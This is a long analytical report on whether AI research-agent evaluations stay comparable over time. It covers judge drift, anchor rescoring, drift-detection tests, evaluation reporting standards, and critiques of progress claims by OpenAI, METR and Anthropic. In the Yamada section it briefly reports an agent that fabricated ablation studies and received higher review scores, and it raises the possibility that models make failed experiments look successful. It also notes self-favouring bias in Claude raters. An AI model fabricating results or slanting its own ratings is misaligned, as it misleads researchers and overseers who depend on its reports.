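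Even a line fitted to all 220 proposals removed less than 8% of the proposal-to-proposal variation in the gap for either family. A shift in the average captures only the change that all proposals share. If a new judge scores one proposal a point higher and another a point lower, the average gap is zero, so correcting for it leaves both scores a point away from the old ones.

The variation left after the correction has different causes in the two families. Zhang and Yang scored the proposals a second time to see whether the same gaps recurred. For Qwen they mostly did not (a reliability of 0.25, where 1 means perfectly repeatable), so much of the remaining variation is probably noise. This noise would average out over many papers and does little harm to a comparison of agents.

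The gaps were repeatable for Gemma, with a reliability of 0.81. Features such as a proposal's length and the rigor reviewers saw in it predicted 46% of the variation. Such differences do not average out if one agent writes longer papers than another. Rescoring is therefore needed after the Gemma upgrade, even though its average score barely changed.

### Has the agent changed, or the judge?

An evaluator who knows that the judge has changed can rescore all the anchors at once. But a provider may alter a hosted judge without announcing it. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) presents a method for companies that use a judge to monitor an AI product. When scores fall, the method is meant to show whether the product or the judge has changed.

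People first score a set of anchor outputs. During monitoring, the current judge rescores one randomly chosen anchor after every few new outputs, and the software records how far the judge's score is from the human score. A decline in the product's quality can't affect this gap because the anchors never change.

Repeating an ordinary significance test after every new score is unsafe because each check could raise a false alarm, and over hundreds of checks one becomes likely. Li's test avoids this by treating the evidence like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and repeatedly bets that the gap has changed. If it hasn't, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever reaching $100 is at most 1%, however often someone looks. With five scoring criteria and two directions of change, there are ten gamblers, so the chance that any of them reaches $100 by luck is at most 10%.

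A similar test checks for a fall in the product's scores. A stricter judge can also trigger this alarm, so Li's rule includes a waiting period, counted in outputs. If the anchor alarm comes first, or follows the product alarm within the waiting period, the rule attributes the change to the judge. If only the product alarm has gone off when the period ends, the rule attributes the change to the product.

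Li tested the rule on simulated streams of 1,200 chatbot answers or summaries of online posts. Li changed the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, by either replacing it with the more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash or giving it a stricter prompt. The judge rescored one of 200 anchors after every five outputs.

| Test | Chatbot answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| More lenient version: judge blamed | 60 of 60 runs | 50 of 60 |
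| Stricter prompt, waiting period of 50: judge blamed | 91 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
| Stricter prompt, waiting period of 300: judge blamed | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| No change: judge wrongly blamed | 2 of 60 | 2 of 60 |

By comparison, an ordinary test repeated after every anchor score raised a false alarm in 75% of the unchanged chatbot streams and 67% of the summary streams.

The rule never attributed the score change to the product for the lenient version, partly because the product alarm is designed to respond only to falling scores. The stricter prompt is the harder test. In half of those runs the product had also become worse, and attributing the change to the judge still counted as correct. So when the rule identifies the judge as the cause, that doesn't rule out a decline in the product. It means the product's scores shouldn't be trusted until the judge has been recalibrated.

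The method also needs enough anchor scores to outpace the product alarm. In a test with an artificially harsher judge and a waiting period of 50, Li used only 50 anchors and rescored one after every 20 outputs. The rule wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 chatbot runs where only the judge had changed. It made no such errors with the larger anchor set and more frequent rescoring.

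None of Li's data are research papers, and research evaluations produce far fewer outputs. On chatbot answers, the anchor alarm typically took about 500 outputs to detect the lenient version, which means about 100 anchor scores, but MLR-Bench's full process has only ten tasks. An evaluator of research agents would do better to rescore the whole anchor set before each round and could still use Li's betting test to combine the evidence from successive rounds.

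### Choosing the anchors

Anchors need to cover the quality range of the papers whose scores the evaluator wants to convert. In the laboratory's example, the margin of error was 0.4 points for a score one standard deviation above the anchors' mean. At three standard deviations above, where a new score of 6.8 converts to 8.0, the same formula gives about 0.9. That figure also depends on the straight line continuing that far, which can't be checked without anchors there. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) describes the same weakness in tests with calibrated questions, where estimates become poor for models outside the anchors' range.

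Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, measured how much a badly placed anchor can hurt an evaluation. They use "anchor" in a different sense, to mean a single model whose answers a judge compares with every other model's. They tested 22 models as anchors on 750 prompts.

The strongest and weakest models made the worst anchors. OpenAI's o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the prompts, so those comparisons could not be used to rank the others. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the ranking based on o3 correlated at 0.82 with the ranking from all possible pairs, while the ranking based on the mid-ranked Gemma 3 27B correlated at 0.96. The choice of anchor affected agreement with human rankings at least as much as the choice of judge did.

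A mid-quality anchor is best when there is only one, but linking uses many anchors, and they should be spread across levels of quality. Habba, Itzhak and colleagues found in *Growing Pains* that, for benchmark questions with right answers, a set spread across levels of difficulty predicted models' full scores much better than a set of the questions that individually separated models best.

Habba and colleagues used fixed-parameter calibration. They estimated the difficulty of the anchor questions once, then held those values constant as they added new datasets, so that old results stayed on the same scale. With 100 anchors per dataset, they predicted full scores to within 2 to 3 percentage points. But they needed results from dozens of models to calibrate the questions, and from about a hundred for one of their two collections. Few open-ended research tasks have results from that many agents,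 so the method is hard to apply to them at present.

The number of anchors needed depends on their purpose, and detecting a change takes fewer than correcting for it. By rescoring 20 essays, Sunkavalli could detect four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time, but detecting the smallest change, 19 points out of 1,000, took about 100. Zhang and Yang put the minimum for their audit at about 24 anchors, deliberately chosen to include both sound and flawed proposals. When they drew eight anchors at random, they could not compare sound and flawed proposals in 62% of the draws.

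The anchors should also be the same kind of work as the papers being compared. Mistral-Small 3.2 stopped distinguishing between research proposals but still worked as a judge of code, so code anchors would not have revealed the failure. Hand-picked anchors can mislead even within one field. Gemma 4 appeared 0.30 standard deviations stricter on Zhang and Yang's anchors but only 0.11 stricter on the wider set of proposals.

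Storing only an agent's best-scoring papers as anchors is also a mistake, because luck raised some of their scores and even an unchanged judge would tend to score them lower the second time. An evaluator can avoid this bias by choosing anchors based on one set of scores, then comparing the new judge's scores with a second, independent set from the old judge.

Secrecy matters for anchors as it does for exam questions. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) notes that exposing test content changes what scores mean, so secure testing programmes publish their specifications but not their live questions. Judges may also recognize public anchors, just as they may recognize material from a public archive. The gap between the two Qwen versions was 0.155 standard deviations larger on the proposals that Qwen 3.6 recognized than on the rest. Those proposals were also older and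 better rated, so recognition may not be the cause, but an evaluator cannot subtract such an effect from a conversion. Keeping the anchors private reduces the risk, although the provider of a hosted judge still receives them each time the judge scores them.

Even secret anchors lose novelty as the field moves on. Li recommends having people rescore them periodically so that the reference stays current. The evaluator also needs new anchors as agents improve, because the old ones will eventually all be weaker than the papers under test. The evaluator should add them while the current judge is still available, so that both it and its successor can score them.

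## What must a report record so that later results can be compared with it?

An evaluator needs stored anchors and their scores to link old and new results, the old outputs to rescore them, and each agent's compute budget to compare agents fairly. An evaluator can use these methods in 2027 only if someone kept this material in 2025, and most published results come with far less.

### What current reports leave out

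Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a public database, described in *Evaluation Cards*, that links evaluation results to descriptions of the benchmarks and models. They chose its fields after reviewing 52 papers on evaluation practice. By June 2026, the database held 101,955 results from 30 organizations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks.

Their software checks whether each result includes the minimum information needed to rerun the test. For an ordinary test, this is only the temperature and the maximum number of tokens the model may write. For an agent, it also includes the plan (the steps of the evaluation) and the limits on time, messages and tokens. At least one of these fields was missing for 96.5% of results, and every agent result lacked both the plan and the limits.

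Developers reported these settings less often than outside evaluators did. For 180 model-benchmark pairs that both groups had reported, developers filled in none of the basic fields, while outside evaluators filled in 16.6% on average.

Some of these gaps may exist only in the database, because much of its content comes from leaderboards and papers, and software that imports a score can miss a setting described in an appendix. But recording temperature and token limits is only a minimal requirement for open-ended research, where the judge, the scaffold and the rule for choosing among attempts matter more.

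Readers can rarely check one report against another, because only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the pairs.

### What the comparability signal would miss

When several reports cover the same model, benchmark and metric, Reuel and colleagues flag them if

(highest score − lowest score) / (top of scale − bottom of scale) > 0.05

This rule applies to reports from different parties and to different setups used by the same party. GPT-5's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, ranges from 84.7% to 98.9% depending on who reported it, so the software flags the score and lists any recorded differences in setup.

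Of the 181 groups of scores that allowed comparison between organizations, 94 (51.9%) exceeded the threshold. This sample is small and probably unrepresentative, and some of the differences may come from mismatched names. For example, two organizations reported 20.9% and 61.8% for "Llama 3.2" on the same benchmark, but Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes. Still, most of these tests have answer keys, so disagreement about scores extends beyond judged papers.

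The signal would be much less useful for open-ended research because it compares reports about the same model, while a claim of progress compares different models. The threshold is also a poor fit. It equals 0.45 points on MLR-Bench's scale of 1 to 10, so a false change of 0.4 points would go unnoticed. Yet scores from two reports that used different random sets of ten tasks would differ by more than 0.45 points about 40% of the time by chance, given the variation between tasks estimated earlier.

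Equal scores can also hide large differences. If one report used a judge that graded a point lower and a budget that raised the agent's score by a point, the published scores would match and the software would not flag the difference.

### Standards already in use

Reuel and colleagues take their results from a shared repository described in *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026). The repository stores each evaluation run in its own file, with the same named fields in every file, and an optional second file holds the individual prompts, answers and scores. Anyone can contribute, and software automatically converts logs from three widely used evaluation programs to this format. By May 2026 the repository covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks.

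The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Japan, wrote *Best Practice* (2026) as official guidance for outside evaluators. It covers automated tests, including those scored by a language model.

| | Every Eval Ever | The network's guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | Optional, but an entry must name every judge and give the prompt | Use the same rubric and graders for all outputs, check judges against people and keep their logs |
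| Agents | Optional fields for tools, plan, sandbox and number of attempts | Out of scope |
| Budgets | Optional limits on time, messages and tokens | Record reasoning effort and the number of trials |
| Main users | Benchmark operators, software developers and researchers | Outside evaluators |

For agents, the guidance refers readers to other documents, including a draft from NIST, the US standards agency. NIST invited comments on the draft until 31 March 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

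Every Eval Ever comes closest to what open-ended research needs, but its contributors are still working out some of the relevant parts. Batzner and colleagues acknowledge that the cost of a run is hard to calculate from the records, and that the format only partly supports human preferences and multi-agent systems. In the project's July 2026 *Review summary*, which lists 79 open comments, one contributor asks how to record a system that passes work between models, as MLR-Agent does when it passes its experiments to Claude Code.

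Another approach is to grade the reports. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a checklist for developers' reports on whether their models could help someone cause chemical or biological harm. A report earns 1 point for each item it satisfies, 0.5 for each it partly satisfies and 0 for each it does not satisfy. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three developers' reports with the checklist.

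Grades like these may encourage better reporting, but a high total does not make two scores comparable. Reuel and colleagues also calculate a completeness score, the average over 28 fields. A benchmark with 27 of them filled in scores 96%, even if the missing field is the one needed for a comparison.

### A minimum record

A report should record enough for a later evaluator to either keep each term in the score's formula the same or measure how much it changed. For example, the evaluator needs the judge's exact version and prompt to reuse the same judge, and old outputs scored by both judges to measure the effect of a change of judge.

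| Field | What to record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Exact release of every model, scaffold version, tools and web access | Running the same agent again, or changing only the model |
| Tasks | Task versions and the score on each task | Comparing agents on the tasks they share |
| Budget | Limits and actual use: hours, tokens, money with the price list, GPU type and hours, parallel agents | Giving a later agent the same resources |
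| Attempts | Every attempt, including failures, and who or what chose the scored ones | Comparing averages with averages and best results with best results |
| Judge | Version, full prompt, settings, materials shown, shortening, parser and averaging rule | Telling whether the judge's severity cancels out |
| Raw judge replies | The full text of every reply | Finding scoring errors and recalculating scores |
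| Reviewers | Recruitment, expertise, workload, rating form, rules on AI use and who has reviewed before | Judging whether two reviewer pools are alike |
| Anchors | Every score for every anchor, with dates | Converting scores from a new judge or pool |
| Repeats and uncertainty | Number of agent runs and judge repeats, their spread, and what the interval covers | Telling a change from noise |
| Archived outputs | Papers, code and logs, with checksums | Rescoring with a later judge |

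A checksum is a short code calculated from a file. It changes if anyone alters the file, so two evaluators can compare checksums to tell whether they have the same version.

Raw replies are worth recording because they can show that a score is wrong. When Batzner and colleagues reran some public tests, they found that Pythia, a family of open-weight models, had received zeros on one of them because the stored answers were empty. In their own run, the models wrote answers and earned scores that were low but above zero. A reader who saw only the published average would have taken Pythia for a very weak model.

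A report should also record the judge's replies. Yang and colleagues hadn't kept the replies from their debate experiment, so they couldn't determine how many unreadable replies had counted as votes without rerunning the whole experiment. They now recommend recording how many replies the parser could read and what it did with the rest.

Repeated scorings by a judge also need to be newly generated each time. Komarla and Szymanski (2026) designed *MERCI Cards* as a record for AI tools used in professional work such as criminal justice. Each card includes the spread between the judge's repeated scorings. They make sure the provider doesn't return a saved copy of its first reply, which would make the judge look perfectly consistent. They issue a new card after each revision of the tool and compare scores only on the rubric criteria that stayed the same.

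An uncertainty interval is easy to misread unless the report explains which sources of variation it covers. An interval based on repeated scoring of the same papers can be very narrow because it leaves out the variation from which tasks happened to be included. Publishing the score for each task lets readers calculate the interval they need and use better statistical methods. On results from 22 models, NIST found that a more detailed statistical model often estimated uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

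### One record, filled in

The invented laboratory could have kept this record of its 2025 evaluation. All the details are made up.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Score | 5.6 out of 10 |
| Agent | Model A, release of 14 May 2025, for all steps; scaffold 1.3; literature search limited to papers before June 2025 |
| Tasks | 20 tasks, version 1.0; score on each task attached |
| Budget limit per attempt | 12 hours, $40, 8 hours on one H100 GPU, no parallel agents |
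| Average use per attempt | 9 hours, $31, 5.5 GPU hours; 18 million input and 0.85 million output tokens at June 2025 prices |
| Attempts | 3 per task; 57 of 60 produced a paper; all count, and a missing paper scores 1 |
| Judge | Model K, release of 2 June 2025; prompt and settings attached; reads paper and code; 6 outputs shortened |
| Judge replies | 3 per paper, 171 in total; 2 were unreadable and the laboratory requested them again |
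| Reviewers | 2 for each of 15 papers; paid, recruited from conference reviewers; no AI use allowed; average 5.1, against 5.5 from the judge |
| Anchors | 24 papers of varied quality; average 5.0, standard deviation 1.0; individual scores attached |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval of 5.1 to 6.1, for a new set of similar tasks |
| Archive | 57 papers and the code and logs of all 60 attempts; checksums attached |

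Suppose the 2026 record lists limits of $20 and 4 GPU hours. A reader can see that the laboratory halved both. If token prices also halved, the later agent could still use as many tokens as before, and only its GPU time would be lower.

The laboratory can rerun the 2026 agent with the 2025 allowance of tokens and GPU hours, then have the new judge score those papers and the 57 old ones. The record also shows that the old average of about 5.8 covers only the 57 delivered papers and leaves out the three missing ones. The laboratory can therefore avoid comparing it with a later average that includes failed attempts, which would make the new agent look worse than it is. Because both agents attempted the same tasks, the laboratory can compare them task by task, which removes the noise from differences in task difficulty.

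### Is it worth the cost?

Most of this record is easy to produce because the evaluation software already has the information, and storing text and code is cheap. Human reviewers and repeated runs are expensive. The network's guidance does not specify which items an evaluator with limited resources should prioritize.

A sensible rule is to start with whatever can't be recovered later, which means the outputs, the judge's exact version and prompt, its raw replies, and the agent's logs and resource use. Evaluators can't rescore outputs they have deleted, but if they kept the outputs and the old judge's scores for them, they can still choose anchors from the archive even if they set none at the start.

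Replacing lost material can be expensive. Rerunning the invented agent would cost about $1,860 in model fees, if the provider still sold the model. Batzner and colleagues estimate that reproducing the results in their repository would cost about $221,000 with a mid-priced model and a judge, or about $4,100 with a very cheap model and no judge. Their estimates are rough, assume 1,000 short questions per test, and leave out the extra cost of agents.

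### Forms that nobody completes

Reuel and colleagues note that people have not widely adopted documentation that they must fill in by hand. In their own database, for example, developers can use an optional field to report whether a model or benchmark is still maintained, but nobody had filled it in for any of the 635 benchmarks.

Every Eval Ever reduces the work by reading logs automatically and accepting incomplete records. This has helped it grow, but the service that ran the model is missing or marked unknown for 98% of results. If the format had required that information, the repository would probably contain far fewer results.

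For open-ended research, an evaluation program could fill in most of the record during the run, and people would add only the reviewer details and selection rules. Benchmark maintainers could then refuse to list scores that lack the essential fields. This is more practical than requiring the same of every AI evaluation, because few teams run these benchmarks and the runs already take days.

Compulsory forms also carry a risk. Reuel and colleagues warn that developers may present a high completeness score as evidence of a good evaluation, when it shows only that they documented the evaluation. Developers could get a high score even if the judge they documented were useless.

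### What can stay private

Companies have good reasons not to publish everything. A scaffold may be a trade secret, an agent's paper may contain valuable unpublished research, and reviewers may want to stay anonymous. Tasks and anchors also become less useful once developers can train on them. A trusted third party could hold this material and publish the results of checks on it.

| Public | Held by a third party |
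|---|---|
| Names and releases of the models; scaffold version and checksum | Scaffold code |
| Kinds of task, a few retired examples and the score on each task | Tasks still in use |
| Budget, number of attempts and selection rule | Full logs |
| Judge version, rubric and a checksum of the prompt | Full judge prompt and raw replies while the test is in use |
| How the evaluators recruited reviewers, and the rating form | Reviewers' names |
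| Number and kind of anchors, with their scores | Anchor papers |
| A list of outputs with checksums | Unpublished papers and code |

The checksums let readers confirm that two evaluations used the same scaffold or prompt without seeing the files themselves. They don't show how much two files differ, since changing one comma produces a new checksum. The third party would have to inspect or run both versions to find that out.

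Keeping the tasks private has a precedent. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a government programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen. The programme starts with models that process images and text, so it doesn't cover research agents, but a similar programme could keep an archive of papers and rescore them when a new judge appears.

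This arrangement moves some of the problem to the third party, which would need secure storage, funding that lasts longer than one project, and independence from the companies it checks. It would also need permission to run new judges on old papers. It could avoid sending those papers to commercial providers by running an open-weight judge on its own computers.

### When a complete record still isn't enough

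Some differences between scores disappear once a report explains how each score was calculated. Perplexity, for example, measures how well a model predicts text. Batzner and colleagues give two perplexities for Llama-2-7B on the same text, 5.47 and 8.79. The model's total error was the same, but one program divided it by the number of tokens and the other by the number of words. Anyone who knows both counts can convert one figure exactly into the other.

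No such formula exists for a change of judge. If one report used Claude Opus 4.6 and another used Opus 5.5, a reader still can't correct their accept shares, because the gap Guo found depended on the papers. Budgets have the same problem, because a reader who knows that one agent had twice as much GPU time still can't tell what the other would have done with it.

MLR-Agent's scores of 4.70 and 3.10 also aren't comparable. Both reports give enough detail to show this, but no further detail would show which agent wrote the better papers. To find that out, the same judge would have to score both sets of papers.

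## Do published claims of progress over time meet these conditions?

One well-known claim of progress did use a single judge for all the papers. Yamada and colleagues ran The AI Scientist with older and newer language models, and the system's Automated Reviewer gave the newer models' papers higher scores. Three other widely quoted claims use different kinds of measurement. OpenAI tracks how often agents succeed at tasks its researchers delegate to them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of the tasks an agent can complete. Anthropic estimates the share of its research and development that its Claude models lead.

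The same questions apply to all four claims: whether one judge version scored the outputs from every date, whether the agents had the same tasks and budget, whether anyone has checked the scores against people's, and whether the judge can still separate outputs at the top of the scale. A claim that fails some of these tests may still show that ability rose, but showing how fast it rose or what level it has reached requires stronger evidence.

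### Higher scores for newer models

The Automated Reviewer, which runs on o4-mini, writes five independent reviews of a paper's PDF based on the NeurIPS guidelines, then combines them in the role of a senior reviewer. Yamada and colleagues found that papers scored higher when the agent's core model was released later (p < 0.00001).

The same judge scored every paper, so judge drift cannot explain the trend. The tiny p-value only makes chance an unlikely explanation, and even that depends on which observations the test treats as independent. If ten models write twenty papers each, there are 200 papers but only ten release dates, and papers by the same model tend to be similar.

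The tasks were narrow, since all the papers in this comparison used two image datasets, Waterbirds (birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds) and CelebA (faces of celebrities). Researchers use both to test whether an image classifier relies on misleading clues, such as the background. Higher scores on these tasks aren't evidence that agents have improved at designing language models or proving theorems. Waterbirds dates from 2019, so newer models have probably trained on more papers about it.

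Which part of the agent changed also matters. By default, Claude Sonnet 4 writes the code, OpenAI's o3 generates ideas and criticizes the code, and GPT-4o inspects the plots. If the team replaced only the model that writes the code, the trend mainly reflects better coding and is weak evidence about the agent's ability to choose research questions. A larger search budget can also raise scores by itself. The budget is measured in experiments, not tokens, so a newer model that writes more at each step may also have used more compute.

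Yamada and colleagues did check the judge against human decisions on human papers.

| | Papers from 2017–2024 | Papers from 2025 | Human committees, NeurIPS 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 69% | 66% | 66% |
| Plain accuracy | 65% | 63% | 73% |
| F1 score | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.49 |

The F1 score is high when a reviewer finds most of the accepted papers without accepting many others. The 2025 column is the fairer test because o4-mini could have seen the older papers' decisions in training. The judge does as well as people on one measure, better on another and worse on the third, partly because it accepts far more papers than the human committees did. Yamada and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is inexact because the human figures come from a different conference.

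None of this shows that the judge can rank AI-written papers by research quality. Newer models may just write prose that o4-mini scores higher. They may also be better at making a failed experiment look successful, which would be hard to detect for a judge that reads only the PDF. Miyai and colleagues saw review scores rise when their agent fabricated ablation studies.

Two inexpensive checks would help test the trend. One model could rewrite all the papers in the same neutral style before the judge scores them again, as Guo did with critiques. Experts could also read a sample of papers from old and new models without knowing which model wrote each one. The workshop reviewers read only three of the system's papers, which is too few to test a trend.

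The judge's scores still have room to rise, since it rates papers from recent models as close to borderline for a workshop. But the judge is too lenient for those ratings to establish the papers' absolute quality. Adding a 2027 model would probably mean rescoring the old papers with a new judge, since o4-mini may no longer be available.

### Success on delegated tasks

OpenAI measures its agents on real work. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the share of tasks the agents completed without help rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

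OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how the company measured success from January to July. An AI agent, which OpenAI calls an "agentic classifier", judges whether each task succeeded. OpenAI groups the tasks by how long they would take a person and leaves out those with uncertain outcomes. It also drops any point on its chart with fewer than 50 work sessions or 50 users, which limits noise.

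OpenAI does not state in that report whether one version of the classifier scored every month. If the version changed, a more lenient one would count more tasks as successes. If the new version also estimates how long tasks take, longer estimates would raise the success rate in every group.

To see why, suppose agents succeed less often as tasks get longer, and split each group into a shorter and a longer half.

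| Group | Success, shorter half | Success, longer half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 hours | 65% | 55% | 60% |
| 2–4 hours | 45% | 35% | 40% |
| 4–8 hours | 25% | 15% | 20% |

Now suppose a new classifier estimates every task as about 40% longer than the old one did, while the agents' work stays the same. The longer half of each group moves into the next group up. The 2–4 hour group then contains the tasks with success rates of 55% and 45%, so its average rises from 40% to 50%. The 4–8 hour average rises from 20% to 30%.

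In this invented example, the estimates would have to more than double to produce gains as large as OpenAI's. That seems unlikely, but a smaller shift could explain part of the rise. OpenAI could test this by running its current classifier on the task records from March. The researchers who delegated the tasks could also say whether a random sample of them had really succeeded.

The excluded tasks are less worrying. Suppose OpenAI left out a fifth of tasks in both months. The true success rate in March would be between 18%, if all the excluded tasks failed, and 38%, if they all succeeded. In October it would be between 37% and 57%. These ranges barely overlap, so exclusions on that scale could hide a decline of at most about one percentage point.

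### Which tasks do researchers hand over?

The tasks also changed. In January, agents used most of their tokens on research and infrastructure code. By August they were doing more of every kind of work, notably technical help and monitoring training runs. High-level planning was still a tiny fraction of the total.

The mix of tasks matters because agents are much better at some tasks than others. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports 79% success for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of task, and monitoring grew from 5% to 40% of the total, average success would rise from 28% to 47% even if the agents did not improve.

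The real mix has many more kinds of task, so this exaggerates the effect. It could also work the other way. OpenAI notes that researchers increasingly delegate longer and higher-level tasks, which would lower the success rate and hide some of the agents' improvement. The way to separate these effects is to calculate success for each kind of task and average the results with fixed weights:

fixed-mix success in month t = w₁r₁(t) + w₂r₂(t) + … + wₖrₖ(t)

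Here r is the success rate for one kind of task in that month, and w is that kind's share of tasks in a chosen reference month. Because the shares are fixed, only the success rates can change the result. This still does not correct for researchers learning to pick the easier tasks of each kind or to write better instructions.

The compute budget also changed. The median researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October, at list prices. Some of that increase paid for more tasks and some may have paid for more work on each task, but the daily total does not separate the two.

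The September and November figures also don't form a single series, because the September success rates include tasks where a person stepped in, while the November figures include only unaided successes. In September, more than half of the successful 4–8 hour tasks had at least one intervention.

The series is good evidence that OpenAI's researchers now get more finished work from agents. It is unclear how much of the doubling comes from better models. The series also covers mainly tasks with checkable outcomes, and the researchers OpenAI interviewed still criticized the agents' research judgment.

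### METR's time horizon

METR's best-known measure avoids language-model judges for most tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long human experts need. METR times people on a set of tasks, runs models on the same tasks, and fits a curve like this one:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

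P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon and β controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The same curve gives an 80% horizon, which is always shorter. When β is 1, it is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

Most of the tasks involve software or machine learning engineering, not open-ended papers. Every model faces the same tasks, which is a great advantage, but a fixed set eventually becomes too easy. METR (2026) noted in February that most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less.

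Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours and that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about twelve. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Long tasks are scarce, and METR more often has to guess how long a person would take on them.

That interval spans 3.6 doublings. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's plot showed the horizon doubling every four months. At that rate, the uncertainty about one model covers more than a year of progress. Even if the five-hour estimate for Opus 4.5 were exact, the step to Opus 4.6 could imply a doubling time anywhere from three weeks to two and a half years. The uncertainty is probably smaller when comparing the two models directly, because they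 attempted many of the same tasks, but the step between two releases is still a poor guide to the rate of progress.

### Does the trend survive changes of method?

METR changed its task set and evaluation software in January 2026. To connect the old and new estimates, it reran 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. The new estimates generally fell within the old confidence intervals. This is reassuring, but the check is incomplete, partly because some of the older models were no longer available and others needed changes to their scaffolds.

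In March, a METR researcher reported that fixing a mistake in the statistical model had cut the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and those of older models by less. METR warned that such modeling choices matter more as models solve more of the task set. A 20% cut is only about a third of a doubling. If the horizon had appeared to double every four months for two years, cutting the last estimate by 20% and leaving the first unchanged would lengthen the doubling time to about 4.2 months.

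This correction has fairly little effect on the long-run trend, although it could change the apparent order of two recent models. Errors in individual estimates can make a comparison between neighbouring releases unreliable without much affecting a trend over several years.

METR replaced the plot again in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer tasks and some that were more open-ended. In one of the open-ended tasks, models designed new evaluations for AI, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

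These additions come closest to open-ended research, but they bring back the problems of human scoring. A result of zero useful evaluations also can't show a trend yet because, as with the zeros in *Into the Unknown*, an agent could improve a great deal before producing its first useful one. The result does indicate the level of one ability in late 2026.

### One set of results, two rates of progress

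METR's curve can also be fitted to OpenAI's delegated tasks. If the typical task length is 2.8 hours in one group and 5.7 hours in the other, the published success rates give these rough horizons.

| | March | October | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

Progress looks rapid, and similar to METR's trend, when measured by the tasks that agents complete half the time, but slow when measured by the tasks they complete 80% of the time. Both rows come from the same four numbers. The 80% row is weaker because it extrapolates the curve to tasks of a few minutes from data on tasks of at least two hours.

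Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, emphasizes this gap. Naam extrapolated METR's results to the best models of September and got an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times the central estimate for OpenAI's internal work. The internal estimate is therefore about 12 minutes, close to the rough figure above. When Naam matched the estimates to the models actually in use, the gap was still 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google.

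Naam concludes that benchmarks badly overstate what agents can do in practice. This is persuasive as a warning about agents' level of ability, because METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a checkable result, and real work often has neither. But an 80% target is hard to meet on delegated tasks. If 15% of them are impossible, for example because the researcher's idea cannot work, an agent has to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. The two horizons measure success on different work, so neither is the agent's true horizon.

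### Claude's share of Anthropic's research

*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post by Anthropic, estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. According to The Rundown AI, Claude counts as leading a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. Anthropic weights tasks by human working time, and the ratings come partly from Claude.

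A share like this is sensitive to how much Claude must contribute before the rater counts a task as led by Claude. Suppose Claude's contribution is normally distributed across tasks. A new rater whose threshold was half a standard deviation higher would then report 13% instead of 26%, and one whose threshold was half a standard deviation lower would report 44%.

A change of rater could explain the whole rise from 1% to 26%. The rise takes a large shift, 1.7 standard deviations, but the fall in accept share that Guo found between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 is equivalent to 1.6 on the same kind of scale. The later rater would, however, have to give Claude more credit than the earlier one. Rating both months with the same Claude version would rule out this explanation.

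Even if the rater stayed the same, its ratings could be wrong. Han and Kim found that some Claude models rate Anthropic's models more favourably and others rate them more harshly, so the direction of any bias is hard to guess. To check Claude's ratings, people would have to rate a sample of each month's tasks without seeing those ratings or the dates.

If Anthropic recalculates the weights every month, a shift of staff towards work that Claude already leads would raise the index without any new ability. Using one month's weights throughout would prevent this, but the index would gradually stop reflecting the company's current work.

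Claude's share probably did rise, since OpenAI's researchers also delegated far more work over the same months. The 26% figure is less certain. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its systems and have them monitor measures like this one, which could provide the independent check the figure lacks. Even if correct, the figure measures how people and Claude divide the work, so it could rise because managers changed how teams operate.

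### An outside estimate of the pace

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, by METR, estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged that help from AI probably explains most of the acceleration.

The estimate has the advantage of coming from outside the company, and its interval excludes zero acceleration. But METR did not run a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can't repeat the analysis.

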